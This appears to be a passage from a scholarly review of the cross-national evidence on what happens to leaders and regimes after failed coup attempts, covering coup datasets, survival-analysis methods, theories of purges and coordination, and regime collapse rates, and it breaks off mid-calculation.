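# What happens to leaders and regimes after they defeat a coup attempt: the cross-national evidence

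## How failed coups are defined and counted

A coup attempt is an illegal, overt move by the military or other state insiders to unseat the sitting executive. About half of all attempts since 1946 have failed, meaning that the plotters never took power or lost it within days. Political scientists have written a lot about the causes of coups and the aftermath of successful ones, but they began to study the aftermath of failed ones seriously only in the past decade or so. Their basic question is whether a government that defeats a coup becomes safer.

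The answer depends on whether the outcome studied is the leader staying in office, the regime surviving, or the country avoiding a later successful coup, whoever is in charge by then. A regime is the group from which leaders come and the rules by which it chooses them, so it may outlast the leader or fall at the same time.

In Burundi, a king who survived a coup attempt lost power a few months before the monarchy fell. King Mwambutsa survived the attempt in late 1965 and moved to France. *Coup d'État Events, 1946-2015 Codebook* (Marshall and Marshall, 2016) reports that his son, who had been ruling on his behalf, declared himself king in July 1966. The monarchy lasted until that November, when the army officer Michel Micombero overthrew it. Researchers would date the loss to July if they follow leaders and to November if they follow regimes, and would record a government victory if they code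 only the outcome of the 1965 attempt.

Successful coups also differ in whether they end the regime or only replace the leader. The *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators Supplementary Coup Data Appendix* lists 78 successful coups in autocracies between 1970 and 2006. The regime survived 40 of them and fell in the other 38. A study of regime survival will therefore miss some coups that removed a leader.

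### The Powell and Thyne rules

Much of the statistical work on failed coups relies on a list that Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne began. They define a coup attempt by its target, perpetrators and tactics, and use a time limit to separate success from failure (*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, 2011).

A coup attempt must target the chief executive. A revolt by Nepalese police against their officers over bad food was a mutiny, because nobody challenged the prime minister. In 1959 the Argentine military forced President Frondizi's cabinet to resign, but Frondizi stayed in office, so the event does not count either.

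The perpetrators must belong to the state, but they need not be soldiers. In 1962 the prime minister of Senegal, Mamadou Dia, attempted a coup and failed because he could not win enough support in the army. A list restricted to military plotters would leave out failures like his and make coups look more successful than they are. Foreigners may help but may not take the lead. The 1953 coup in Iran counts, despite the CIA's part in it, because Iranians carried it out, while the fall of Idi Amin in 1979 does not, because the Tanzanian army drove him from Uganda.

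The move must also be illegal and overt, though it need not be violent. A Thai general who bluntly advised the prime minister to step down in 2008 broke no law, so his advice does not count. An attempt is overt if someone visibly tried to take power, and a prosecutor's later allegation at a trial is not enough. Powell and Thyne also exclude self-coups, in which a sitting leader seizes powers the constitution does not give him, because the leader is the perpetrator rather than the target.

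A coup attempt succeeds if the perpetrators seize power and hold it for at least seven days; otherwise it is a failed coup. Powell and Thyne acknowledge that this threshold, which they took from earlier scholars, is "somewhat arbitrary". The main alternative is to ask whether the plotters installed a government of their own choosing, but that is harder to check than how long they held power, because coders would have to know what the plotters wanted. For example, the officers who took power in Mauritania in 2005 later held elections in which members of the military could not stand, and it is hard to say whether the resulting government was the one they had chosen.

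The rule groups very different events together as failures. They range from attempts that loyal troops crushed in an hour to the Soviet coup of August 1991, whose leaders kept Mikhail Gorbachev from power for three days. Some failed attempts even coincide with the leader's exit. In the Dominican Republic, General Echevarría moved against the ruling Council of State on 16 January 1962, and his own men arrested him within two days. But President Joaquín Balaguer had resigned, and by 18 January the country had a new president. A study that assumes the leader survived because the coup failed will get cases like this wrong.

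Powell and Thyne built their list by merging 14 earlier datasets into 2,141 candidate events, many of them duplicates, and then searching newspapers and other records for the 1,259 that still needed checking. They excluded 809, including 171 for which they found no evidence that anything had happened, 167 in which nobody had made an overt move, and 153 that were rebel offensives. With a few additions, the final list has 457 attempts in 94 countries between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded and 230 failed.

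The split between successes and failures is even overall but varies by period and country. Twelve of the 18 attempts from 2003 to 2010 succeeded, for instance. Zhu Qi's *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* (2024), which uses a later version of the same data, lists 491 attempts, of which 245 succeeded and 246 failed. Bolivia had the most attempts, with 11 successes in 23, while all 13 attempts in Venezuela failed. The 491 attempts amount to about 4 percent of the more than 12,000 country-years since 1950 (a country-year is one country observed for one year), so even a large study has few cases.

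Powell and Thyne (2026) still update their dataset. On 29 August 2026 they tentatively added an attempt in Niger that had begun that day and promised to code its outcome within a week. They also said that larger updates in the following weeks would substantially revise the data. Any count from this source is therefore provisional, including for past decades.

### Other lists of coups

*The Varieties of Coups D'état* (Chin, Carter and Wright 2021) introduced Colpus, the closest rival to Powell and Thyne's data. Colpus starts in 1946, and its main addition is to distinguish attempts to replace the leader within the existing regime from attempts to replace the regime itself. Serving members of the security forces took part in over 96 percent of its attempts, and nearly three-quarters of attempts took place in dictatorships. Colpus also uses a slightly different list of leaders. Powell and Thyne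 count attacks on the sitting executive, while Colpus includes attacks on the regime leader, the person who heads the ruling group. In some countries, that person is a general or party chief standing behind a nominal president.

Coders must partly guess the aim of a failed attempt, because nobody sees what the plotters would have done in office. The *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* appendix draws the same distinction and explains each classification. In April 1970 three Haitian Coast Guard ships shelled the presidential palace and then fled to the American base at Guantánamo. The coders call this a failed attempt at regime change because the commander came from a service that President François Duvalier had sidelined, and they infer that he would have excluded the Duvalier family from power. In April 1989 junior officers abducted Haiti's military ruler, Prosper Avril, and the coders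 class that as a failed attempt to reshuffle the leadership. The appendix acknowledges that these judgments are subjective, which is useful because an attempted reshuffle threatens a leader without necessarily threatening the regime.

The broadest list is the *Coup d'État Project* from the University of Illinois's Cline Center, which covers 1945 to early 2026 and contains 1,161 events: 472 realized coups, 408 attempted coups and 281 conspiracies. It counts attempts to overthrow any branch of a national government, not just the executive, and includes self-coups and attempts initiated by rebels. It classifies the attack on the United States Capitol on 6 January 2021 as both a dissident coup and a self-coup. Powell and Thyne's rules would exclude many of the events in this dataset.

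The share of coups that fail depends heavily on how one counts conspiracies. Without them, 408 of the Cline Center's 880 coups failed, or 46 percent. Counting every conspiracy as a failure raises the figure to 59 percent.

The Center for Systemic Peace, an American research organization, applies a stricter test of success. In its codebook, Marshall and Marshall require the new executive to exercise effective authority for at least a month and the old government's leadership and policies to change substantially. A junta that ruled for two weeks would count as a success for Powell and Thyne but a failure under this test, so the same country could count as having defeated a coup in one study but not in another. The codebook sorts events into successful coups, attempted coups, plots and alleged plots, and the list leaves out countries with fewer than half a million people. Powell and Thyne checked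 434 events from an earlier edition and rejected 124, close to a third of them because they saw no overt attempt.

Patrick McGowan's dataset covers 52 African states from 1958 to 2004 and includes only coups by the military, security forces or police. Powell and Thyne checked 199 of its events and rejected 45, a lower share than for most of their sources. About a quarter of the rejected events involved no overt attempt, and about a sixth were assassination attempts with no sign of a wider conspiracy to take over the government. The dataset is still valuable for the period when African coups were most frequent, but it doesn't cover the run of coups that began on the continent in 2020.

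Albrecht and colleagues cross-checked the attempts in earlier data for their more specialized Coup Agency and Mechanisms dataset, which covers 1950 to 2017 and adds details about who carried out each coup.

| Dataset | Coverage | Test of success | Plots | Counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne | World, 1950 to 2026 | Power held for seven days | Excluded | 491 attempts, 246 failed (2024 count) |
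| Colpus, by Chin and colleagues | World, from 1946 | Regime leader ousted | Excluded | 176 failed in a sample of dictatorships, 1946 to 2010 |
| Cline Center | World, 1945 to early 2026 | Coup "realized" | Separate category | 880 coups, 408 failed; 281 conspiracies |
| Center for Systemic Peace, by Marshall and Marshall | Countries above 500,000 people, 1946 to 2015 in the 2016 codebook | Authority exercised for one month | Two separate categories | 434 events in Powell and Thyne's check of an earlier edition |
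| McGowan | 52 African states, 1958 to 2004 | Power held for one week | Some events without an overt attempt | 199 events in Powell and Thyne's check |

### How much the choice of list matters

The lists of failed coups agree only partly. The *Online Appendix for The Rush to Personalize*, which accompanies a study of dictatorships between 1946 and 2010, compares the lists across the same 20,904 monthly observations. Colpus records a failed coup in 176 of them, and Powell and Thyne record one in 139. The correlation between the two measures is 0.701, where 1 would mean that they always agree.

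That correlation is fairly high but leaves a lot of room for disagreement. If it refers to these same monthly observations, it implies that about 110 failed coups appear in both sources, 66 only in Colpus and 29 only in Powell and Thyne's data. Just over half of the roughly 205 failed coups in either source are therefore in both. Some of the mismatches could be trivial, such as an attempt that one team dated to the end of a month and the other to the beginning of the next. Others reflect real disagreement about whether there was an attempt at all, or whether it failed. A finding about failed coups is much more trustworthy if it holds up with both lists than if it appears with only one.

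Totals also change between versions of a single dataset. The Cline Center's first release to cover the years up to 2019 had 943 events. A later version, covering 1945 to 2023, had 1,000 by the Cline Center's count, and the current one has 1,161. Of the 161 events added in 2025 and 2026, the Cline Center found 113 by reviewing other researchers' lists (66 among cases that Powell and Thyne had discarded and 47 in Colpus) and 48 through its regular annual reviews of potential new events. Conspiracies account for 76 of the net increase, attempted coups for 56 and realized coups for only 29, so most past successful coups were already in the data, while failures and plots are still being added.

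Even a recent, well-reported coup can be put in the wrong category. The Cline Center published version 2.2.1 of its data on 10 February 2026 and replaced it a week later. It had suppressed the files because one event carried an incorrect "conspiracy" label. The event's identification number appears to combine a country code with a date, which would place the event in Guinea-Bissau on 26 November 2025. Army officers ousted President Embaló that day, according to a chronology by the fact-checking organization Dubawa. One wrong label among 1,161 would hardly change a statistical result, but it matters to anyone studying a single country, and errors are presumably harder to notice in an obscure failed attempt from the 1960s.

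Failed coups are easier to miss than successful ones, because a successful coup produces a new head of government while a failed one may leave only a short official statement. Powell and Thyne drew 77 percent of their listed sources from the *New York Times*, and they worried about missing attempts in countries with few Western reporters. They found no statistically significant pattern by region or year among the events they had been unable to confirm. This is somewhat reassuring, but the check could not cover attempts that no earlier scholar had recorded. Marshall and Marshall are confident that their list of successful coups is complete, describe their coverage of failed attempts as good, and trust their coverage of plots least. If the missing events are failures, the true failure rate is somewhat higher than the usual figure of one half.

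### Plots, mutinies and invented coups

A plot is a reported conspiracy that was stopped or abandoned before any overt move. Plots are the least reliable category in all of these data, mainly because the government is often the only witness. It announces the plot, names the plotters and decides how much evidence to release. Powell and Thyne point out that governments can invent or exaggerate plots to justify repression, and Marshall and Marshall make the same point about the allegations in their fourth category. In October 2000, for example, the Haitian government arrested eight senior police officers over an alleged plot. No one had tried to take power, so there is no way to know whether anyone would have.

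Requiring an overt act removes most of this problem, though a government can also stage an attempt. The *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* appendix has a separate marker for suspected fakes, used when the leader is the only source of evidence and opponents accuse him of staging the event to get rid of rivals. Researchers can then rerun their analysis without those cases, which is worth doing because a staged attempt followed by a purge would look exactly like a real one that had strengthened the leader.

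However, leaving out plots can also mislead. Suppose a leader survives an attempt and then builds a much better network of informers. Officers may conspire as often as before, but the police now arrest them earlier, so their conspiracies drop out of the data and the count of attempts falls. The leader is safer, but it would be wrong to conclude that fewer people want to remove him.

The events in Niger in August 2026 show how hard these decisions are. Soldiers took several positions in the capital, including the international airport and an air base, and tried to break into the grounds of the presidential palace, according to Premium Times' *Niger* (2026). Loyal forces defeated them after several hours. The authorities and much of the early coverage, such as The National's *Niger crushes mutiny attempt at key airbase* (2026), described the event as a mutiny. Salah Ben Hammou's *Niger's Failed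 Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (allAfrica, 2026) instead described it as an apparent attempt to seize power.

Powell and Thyne's rules would count this as a coup attempt if the soldiers meant to unseat the country's ruler, General Tchiani. Their move on the palace suggests that they did. Within about a week, the government had announced that a network led by France was behind the mutiny, a claim France called "pure fiction". This account gives coders little evidence of what the soldiers wanted, because a ruler may prefer the word "mutiny" to make the challenge look small and a foreign culprit to make the army look loyal.

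### Hazard, survival curves, censoring and fixed effects

After listing failed coups, researchers still need a way to tell whether the survivors are safer. The studies that follow rely mainly on four statistical ideas, which one invented example can explain.

Suppose that 20 leaders defeat coups and four of them lose office within a year. The **hazard** is the chance that an event happens in the next period to someone it has not yet happened to, so the hazard of losing office in the first year is 4 out of 20, or 20 percent. The data on another four leaders end after that first year, because they defeated their coups shortly before the researchers stopped collecting data. That leaves 12 leaders to follow through the second year. Three of them lose office, so the second-year hazard is 3 out of 12, or 25 percent.

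A **survival curve** shows the share of leaders still in office as time passes. To get it, one multiplies the chances of getting through each period:

Share surviving two years = (1 − 0.20) × (1 − 0.25) = 0.60

The four leaders whose records stop early are **censored** because they were still in office when the data ended, and nobody knows when they will leave. It would be a mistake to count them as lasting the full two years, which would give 13 survivors out of 20, or 65 percent. Leaving them out would give 9 out of 16, or 56 percent. The survival curve uses only the fact that they made it through the first year. This works as long as the reason their records stop is unrelated to how much danger they were in.

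Studies also need to measure a leader's survival from the day of the coup attempt, and compare it with that of other leaders who had been in office for a similar time. A leader who defeats a coup in his tenth year has already lasted at least nine years, so comparing his total time in office with that of leaders who never faced a coup credits the failed coup with years that came before it.

If a second group has 20 leaders who have faced no coup attempt, and two of them lose office in the year, their hazard is 10 percent, half that of the coup survivors. Researchers often report this comparison as a hazard ratio, which here is 2. It looks as though defeating a coup has doubled the risk of losing office.

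Leaders who survive coup attempts may lose office more often than other leaders even if the attempts have no effect on their chances. In a hypothetical example, every leader has a 25 percent chance of losing office each year in unstable countries and a 5 percent chance in stable ones, whether or not there is a coup attempt. Coup attempts mostly happen in unstable countries, so 15 of the 20 coup survivors rule there and 5 rule in stable countries. On average, four of them lose office in a year. The comparison group has 5 leaders in unstable countries and 15 in stable ones, and on average two of them lose office. The whole difference comes from where the leaders rule.

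**Fixed effects** address this problem by comparing each country only with itself at other times, which cancels out lasting differences between countries. In the example, the hazard is 25 percent in unstable countries and 5 percent in stable ones, with or without a failed coup, so the method correctly estimates an effect of zero. The same problem comes up with repeated coups. Countries with a recent attempt are more likely to have another, a pattern known as the coup trap. The first attempt may raise the risk of another, or the country may have been prone to coups all along.

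The method cannot control for causes that change over time. A lost war, for example, might both provoke a coup attempt and bring down the leader a year later, and the estimate would then wrongly include the leader's fall as an effect of the attempt. Countries that never had an attempt also add little information about the effect of one, which shrinks an already small sample.

Researchers can apply fixed effects to countries, regimes or leader spells (one leader's unbroken period in office), and the choice determines what they can learn. A leader spell ends only once, so comparing a leader with himself over time is of little use for studying whether he will fall. It works better for outcomes that researchers can measure every year he is in power, such as scores for how far a dictator controls appointments and the security forces.

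## Theories of why a failed coup could strengthen or weaken a government

A leader's risk of losing office to a coup depends on how often people try to overthrow him and how often they succeed:

Yearly risk = chance of an attempt × chance that an attempt succeeds

If officers attempt a coup in one year out of ten and half of their attempts succeed, the leader has a 5 percent chance of falling to a coup in any given year. A failed coup might change either number, and the two could move in opposite directions if, for example, officers tried more often but succeeded less often. Most theories about the aftermath concern only one of them, so even a correct theory may not be enough to determine whether the leader is safer.

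### Coups as coordination problems

An officer who hears that a coup has begun usually has to choose a side before he knows who will win, and he may lose his career or his life if he chooses wrong. Naunihal Singh, a political scientist, therefore treats coups as coordination games, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (*Seizing Power*, quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). The side with more guns or more public support can lose if soldiers expect it to lose.

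Singh built this argument partly on interviews about seven coup attempts in Ghana between 1967 and 1981. Most of the officers he interviewed said that their political beliefs had mattered little and that they had backed the side more likely to win, according to Orbach's review of the book, *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017). Singh also applies the idea to the Soviet coup of August 1991. The plotters had much more power than Boris Yeltsin, who led the resistance, but Yeltsin's side convinced the army and the public that soldiers were deserting the plotters in great numbers. The plotters came to doubt that their troops would obey and called off the attack on parliament.

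If expectations decide coups, a failed coup matters because it changes what officers expect next time. *Coordination, Learning, and Coups* (Little 2017) models an army whose officers want to join a coup only if others join too. Once the regime has survived an attempt, its relative strength is common knowledge: every officer knows it and knows that the others know it. Each officer may then stay in barracks because he expects the others to, so grievances shared by all of them could build up for years without producing another attempt. But the model also has equilibria in which attempts continue, so a second attempt would not refute it.

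Boix and Svolik (2009), in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, doubt that expectations matter so much. They think that whether a rebellion against a dictator succeeds depends mainly on "political facts", such as who holds how much power and what his allies gain by supporting him. The disagreement matters most when a leader defeats a coup and then changes nothing. In Little's model, the failure alone can protect him. If Boix and Svolik are right, he is safer only if the attempt altered the balance of power, for example because the plotters lost their commands. Researchers could test this by studying failed coups that did not lead to a purge, though there may not be many of them.

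Orbach accepts that officers try to side with the winner but thinks that Singh underrates ideology and civilians. In February 1936, junior Japanese officers occupied large parts of central Tokyo, and some undecided officers seem to have considered joining them. Then the emperor, whom the army regarded as divine, ordered his generals to put the revolt down, and no one with influence could support it after that. This was the last of at least four serious coup attempts that Orbach counts in Japan from 1930 to 1936. In two of the earlier ones, the plotters backed off when senior generals withdrew their support or prepared to resist. Plausibly, officers learned from those failures only that they needed better allies, but learned in 1936 that the emperor himself would oppose them. If so, some failed coups deter future attempts much more than others.

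### What officers learn from a failure

To see how much a failed coup should change expectations, suppose a leader is equally likely to be strong or weak, and nobody knows which. Coups succeed 30 percent of the time against strong leaders and 70 percent of the time against weak ones, so officers initially give a coup a 50 percent chance of success.

Now imagine 100 such leaders who each face one attempt. Of the 50 strong leaders 35 survive, and of the 50 weak leaders 15 survive. That makes 50 survivors, of whom 35 are strong, so an officer who has seen one coup fail should raise the probability that his leader is strong from 50 to 70 percent. The next coup's expected chance of success is then:

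(0.70 × 0.30) + (0.30 × 0.70) = 0.42

The failure has therefore cut the expected success rate from 50 to 42 percent. If officers still attempt a coup in 10 percent of years, the leader's yearly risk of being overthrown drops from 5 percent to 4.2 percent. But the risk returns to 5 percent if officers try in about 12 percent of years, and it reaches 8.4 percent if they try in 20 percent. Each further failure lowers the expected success rate by less. A second lowers it to 36 percent, and no number of failures can bring it below 30 percent, the rate against a leader everyone knows to be strong.

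The coups in this example removed more of the weak leaders without making any leader stronger. The survivors would still do better against later coups than untested leaders, so a researcher comparing the two groups could easily mistake this sorting for a benefit of having defeated a coup. The problem with unstable countries biases the comparison in the opposite direction, making survivors look worse off.

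The example also assumes that plotters strike at random, but they have good reason to pick weak targets. Suppose that each year they move against 6 percent of strong leaders and 14 percent of weak ones. Then only 30 of every 100 leaders who face an attempt are strong. Twenty-one of them survive, as do 21 of the 70 weak leaders. The survivors are evenly split, so the next coup again has a 50 percent chance of success. With these numbers, the evidence of weakness from the attempt exactly cancels the evidence of strength from its failure. A failed coup therefore makes a leader look strong only if plotters are not very good at picking weak targets.

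Officers should also learn less from a failure that was mostly bad luck. The political scientist Harvey Kebschull pointed out in 1994 that coups often fail for accidental reasons. If luck matters so much that coups succeed 45 percent of the time against strong leaders and 55 percent against weak ones, a failure lowers the expected success rate only from 50 to 49.5 percent. Officers learn much more about the next attempt from watching loyal units fight for the government than from a coup that failed because the plotters' truck broke down.

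Many coups fail partly through bad luck but still reveal something about the government's strength. The German officers who tried to overthrow Adolf Hitler in July 1944 might have killed him if events had gone slightly differently. But Orbach notes that both sides believed soldiers would not follow the generals while Hitler lived, and even supporters of the plot began to desert once the radio announced that he had survived. An officer could reasonably have concluded both that the plotters had been unlucky and that a coup was hopeless as long as Hitler was alive.

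### Purges and the loss of the coup threat

A failed coup also exposes some of the leader's opponents, and he can arrest the organizers before they try again. It puts him on alert, so the next plotters will find it harder to surprise him. Powell, Smith and Chacha add in *Failed coups, democratization, and authoritarian entrenchment* (2019) that the attempt gives him a pretext to remove people who had nothing to do with it.

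Koga (2013), in *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships*, argues that the advantage a leader gains by defeating a coup is temporary. A failed coup shows that enough officers in key posts are loyal to defeat a plot, which discourages others from joining one. But officers who defended the leader against one faction may quarrel with him over something else a few years later. Koga therefore predicts that the risk of a successful coup is lowest just after a failed one and then rises.

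Koga's examples come from Ghana and Congo. Jerry Rawlings defeated coup attempts in Ghana in 1982, 1983 and 1984, and Marien Ngouabi defeated attempts in Congo in 1969, 1970 and 1972. In both countries, the later plotters failed because too few officers joined them, as Koga would expect. But the earlier failures did not stop people from trying. Koga allows for this, since her prediction concerns successful coups and she accepts that a few extremists may strike anyway. The cases fit the idea that a failed coup makes later attempts less likely to succeed better than they fit the idea that it prevents them.

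A leader whose advantage is going to fade has reason to use it quickly, and the obvious way is a purge, removing officers or officials he sees as threats. This is dangerous because the victims may strike first. *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* (Sudduth 2016) gives several examples (Sudduth earlier published as Koga). President Obote of Uganda tried to undermine his army commander, Idi Amin, who overthrew him in 1971. In 1999 Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was out of the country. Musharraf's supporters refused to obey the new chief, and within 17 hours they had seized the main state buildings and arrested Sharif.

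Koga's model explains when a leader can get away with a purge. His rivals compare their chance of overthrowing him today with the chance they will have later, once the purge has weakened them. Suppose that a failed coup has lowered today's chance to 42 percent and that, without a purge, it would recover to 50 percent. The leader can safely remove enough officers to keep the later chance at 42 percent, because his rivals then gain nothing by acting immediately. If he goes any further, they should strike at once. In symbols, the largest safe purge is:

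c = q/p − 1 = 0.50/0.42 − 1 ≈ 0.19

Here p is the rivals' chance today, q is the chance they would expect to have later without a purge, and a purge of size c divides that later chance by 1 + c. The purge turns a temporary advantage into a lasting one. Sudduth's later version adds a downside to purging, so a leader may not purge when the rivals' chance dips only slightly. Both versions assume that everyone knows these chances, but a leader who has just defeated a coup may well overrate his position, purge too many people and provoke the coup he was trying to prevent.

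Sudduth's view that leaders purge when their rivals are too weak to retaliate contradicts the more traditional view that they purge when they feel most threatened. Both views predict a purge after a failed coup, so evidence that survivors purge their armies doesn't show which is right. Evidence on whether the purges provoke new attempts, and whether those attempts succeed, is more useful. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) examines the same problem of timing for counterbalancing, in which a ruler splits his security forces so that they check one another. Counterbalancing also carries a serious risk of retaliation.

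In a dictatorship, a failed coup may change much more than the army's personnel. Svolik (2009) argues in *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* that a dictator's allies restrain him by threatening a coup if he takes more power at their expense. He has to share power only as long as that threat is credible, and after that he can rule more or less as he likes. A failed coup weakens the threat, at least for a time, because the allies most willing to carry it out are now dead, in prison or abroad. The dictator can then take control of appointments or create guard units loyal only to him, which might have provoked a coup a month earlier. Even officers who dislike this may accept it, because the rival faction would probably have pushed them out too if it had won.

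If this theory is right, the dictator's personal control should rise sharply soon after a failed coup, not gradually over the years. It is less clear that more control makes him safe. According to *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which covers the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, sophisticated measures against coups end runs of repeated coups and give rulers time, but the general risk of a coup remains high even for long-serving rulers.

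### How one attempt could lead to another

A failed coup can also reveal that the government has less support than it seemed to have. In June 1990 a group of Zambian soldiers announced that they had overthrown President Kenneth Kaunda, and crowds came out to celebrate in the capital. The coup failed, but Kaunda had seen the public's reaction, and he lost a multiparty election the following year. Powell and colleagues describe the opposing view that a failed coup shows a leader that his legitimacy is in question, which may push him toward reform. The Zambian case is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because nationwide demonstrations over cuts to food subsidies had begun before the coup and were still going on that week. The demonstrations had already shown that the public was angry, so the coup attempt revealed only that some soldiers were prepared to act.

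A failed coup might encourage other discontented officers who had assumed they were alone. It may also lead officers to consider a coup in an army where nobody had seriously done so. The best-known version of this idea is that coups spread between countries. In *The Myth of the Coup Contagion*, Singh examined a twelve-month period in which six coups succeeded and three failed, and found no sign of a contagious wave. Instead, countries that were already prone to coups had them at around the same time. He does think the events exposed a weakening of international norms against coups. His finding doesn't rule out imitation within one army, where officers know the plotters personally and can see what went wrong.

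Fear of a purge is probably the most direct way in which a failed coup could cause another. An officer who had no part in the plot may still have served under a plotter or come from the same region, and he may conclude that he is next. The model by Boix and Svolik shows how this fear can undo the deterrent effect of punishment. Each ally has to decide whether a challenger is offering him enough to make rebellion worthwhile, without knowing exactly how the others see the offer. The smallest offer that will tempt him works out as:

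Smallest tempting offer = s × (b + r)

Here s is the share of allies who must join for the rebellion to succeed, b is what an ally gets by staying loyal, and r is his punishment if the rebellion fails. Suppose half of the allies must join and b and r both equal 1. The challenger must then offer at least 1. If the ruler doubles the punishment, the challenger must offer at least 1.5, so rebellion becomes harder to organize. But if the purge has convinced an ally that he will lose everything even if he stays loyal, b falls to zero, and the minimum offer falls back to 1 even with the doubled punishment.

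Severe punishment therefore deters officers only if they believe that loyalty will protect them. If so, coup attempts should become less common after a leader punishes the actual plotters, and may become more common after he purges whole units or ethnic groups. A new plot by frightened officers might still fail, because they would have to organize it in a hurry under a watchful government.

### The legitimacy argument

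Collier and Hoeffler (2005), in *Coup Traps*, offer a different reason why coups might repeat. Coup plotters can use the government's army, whereas rebels have to raise and pay their own. The soldiers' loyalty normally stops plotters, and a government can earn that loyalty by being legitimate or buy it with good pay and privileges. A government that took power in a coup has trouble establishing legitimacy. It has to claim that its own coup was justified, which gives the next plotters the same excuse, and it has not been around long enough for people to regard it as part of the natural order. One successful coup could therefore lead to others, creating a coup trap.

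Most of this does not apply to a failed coup, because the incumbent stays in office and keeps whatever legitimacy he had from an election or long rule. He doesn't have to defend coups as a way of changing governments, and he can try the plotters as criminals. A failed attempt might weaken the army's habit of obedience, but that is a separate and more speculative claim.

The argument does apply to leaders who survived a coup attempt after seizing power themselves. Rawlings had come to power in a coup, so he was badly placed to tell the plotters of 1982 that soldiers must never overthrow a government. But his problem came from the coup that had succeeded, and researchers who don't separate successful from failed attempts could wrongly attribute it to the failed ones.

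Collier and Hoeffler's statistical test can't show that legitimacy is what makes coups repeat, because it measures the time since the last plot, whether that plot led to a successful coup, a failed one or no overt move. Inkstick Media's *When putsch comes to shove* (2022) quotes Singh as naming "a recent history of successful coups" among three factors that left countries vulnerable to the coups of 2021 and 2022. The other two were low economic development and governments that were neither highly democratic nor highly authoritarian. This fits the legitimacy argument, although a recent successful coup may also just be a sign that coups were always likely in that country.

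### What each theory predicts

The table shows how each theory predicts a failed coup will change a leader's prospects, compared with what they would have been without the attempt.

| Theory | Leader's time in office | New attempts | Success of new attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers learn that the leader is strong | Longer | Fewer | Less frequent |
| The coup failed through bad luck | Little change | Little change | Little change |
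| The leader removes plotters and stays on alert | Longer | Fewer, at least for a time | Less frequent |
| Elites can no longer threaten a dictator | Longer, if he purges without provoking a coup | Fewer | Less frequent |
| The attempt reveals discontent or makes coups thinkable | Shorter | More | No clear prediction |
| Officers fear that they will be purged next | Shorter, if their plots succeed | More, especially after broad purges | No clear prediction |
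| Coups legitimize further coups | Little change, since the coup failed | Little change, since the coup failed | No clear prediction |

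## Whether regimes collapse after failed coups

Most dictatorships that defeat a coup attempt are still in power a few years later, but many would have lasted anyway, which makes it harder to tell whether defeating the coup helped them. Some of those that fall become democracies, so political scientists disagree about whether a failed coup can push a dictator into giving up power.

Research on this subject mostly leaves out democracies and looks at two ways a dictatorship can end. It can democratize, with free and fair elections bringing in a new government, or a different autocratic group can replace it, as when Idi Amin overthrew Milton Obote's civilian government in Uganda in 1971. A coup that only replaces the leader, as in Nigeria in 1975, does not count as a regime change.

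### What became of dictatorships within three years

The table covers dictatorships in the year of a coup attempt and the two years after it, using Powell and Thyne's list of coups. The original counts cover successful coups and all attempts, so subtracting the first from the second gives an estimate for failed coups.

| Period | Coups | New dictatorship | No regime change | Democratization | Total |
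|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 to 1989 | Successful | 70 | 40 | 15 | 125 |
| | All attempts | 85 | 115 | 23 | 223 |
| | Failed (by subtraction) | 15 | 75 | 8 | 98 |
| 1990 to 2015 | Successful | 10 | 2 | 8 | 20 |
| | All attempts | 13 | 21 | 15 | 49 |
| | Failed (by subtraction) | 3 | 19 | 7 | 29 |

Across both periods, about 94 of 127 failed attempts, or 74 percent, brought no regime change. A new dictatorship took over after 18 of them (14 percent), and 15 led to democracy (12 percent). Only 42 of the 145 successful coups, or 29 percent, left the regime in place.

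That gap is unsurprising, since many successful plotters set out to replace the regime and did so. The two groups also differ in who made the attempts. Albrecht and colleagues found that attempts from the lower ranks fail more often, so the failures include many weak challenges that were never likely to bring down a regime.

Democratization followed failed coup attempts much more often after 1990, rising from 8 of 98 attempts to 7 of 29. But it also became more common after successful coups, so the most likely explanation is the general spread of democracy in the 1990s.

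The subtraction is approximate because the three-year periods can overlap. Suppose a dictatorship defeats a coup in 1980 and falls to another in 1981. Its collapse comes within three years of both, so it may be attributed to the failed attempt even though the successful one caused it. If both attempts happen in the same year, the count may include only the successful one. The subtraction does seem to miss some failures. It puts them at 44 percent of attempts before 1990 and 59 percent afterwards, compared with 48 and 63 percent in a direct count.

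A direct count of what followed failed coups also makes the regimes look safer. Six percent of failed coups led to democracy, 3 percent led to a new dictatorship, and 91 percent led to no regime change. The difference between 91 and 74 percent probably comes from a shorter time window or stricter treatment of collapses caused by a later coup.

Neither figure shows whether a failed coup makes collapse more or less likely, because dictatorships also fall without facing a coup. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. The regime data cover 285 dictatorships between 1950 and 2015, and Dahl and Gleditsch (2023), in *Clouds with silver linings*, analyzed 4,097 country-years of non-democratic rule. Even if all 285 dictatorships had collapsed, their average hazard would have been about 285 ÷ 4,097, or 7 percent a year. Over three years that comes to:

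1 − (1 − 0.07)³ ≈ 0.20

The true average must be lower, because many of these dictatorships were still in power in 2015. Regimes fell more often than the average dictatorship if 26 percent of them collapsed after failed coups, but may well have fallen less often if only 9 percent did. The raw counts therefore don't show whether regimes are more or less likely than average to collapse after a failed coup. Any difference could simply reflect the kinds of countries that have coup attempts.

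### Comparing each regime with itself

Regressions with fixed effects for each regime address part of this problem. They use data on the 285 dictatorships to estimate whether a regime was more likely to end in a given year if there had been a coup in that year or the previous two. They also control for the regime's age, the leader's time in office and the calendar year.

Successful coups raised the chance that a new dictatorship would take over by about 19 percentage points during the Cold War and 27 points afterwards. They had no clear effect on democratization; the estimate for the later period was positive but not statistically significant. The results were similar for successful and failed attempts combined.

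It would be a mistake to conclude from this that failed coups destabilize dictatorships. The regressions for all attempts pool failures with successes, so the result is roughly an average of two effects:

Pooled effect ≈ (share that succeed × effect of success) + (share that fail × effect of failure)

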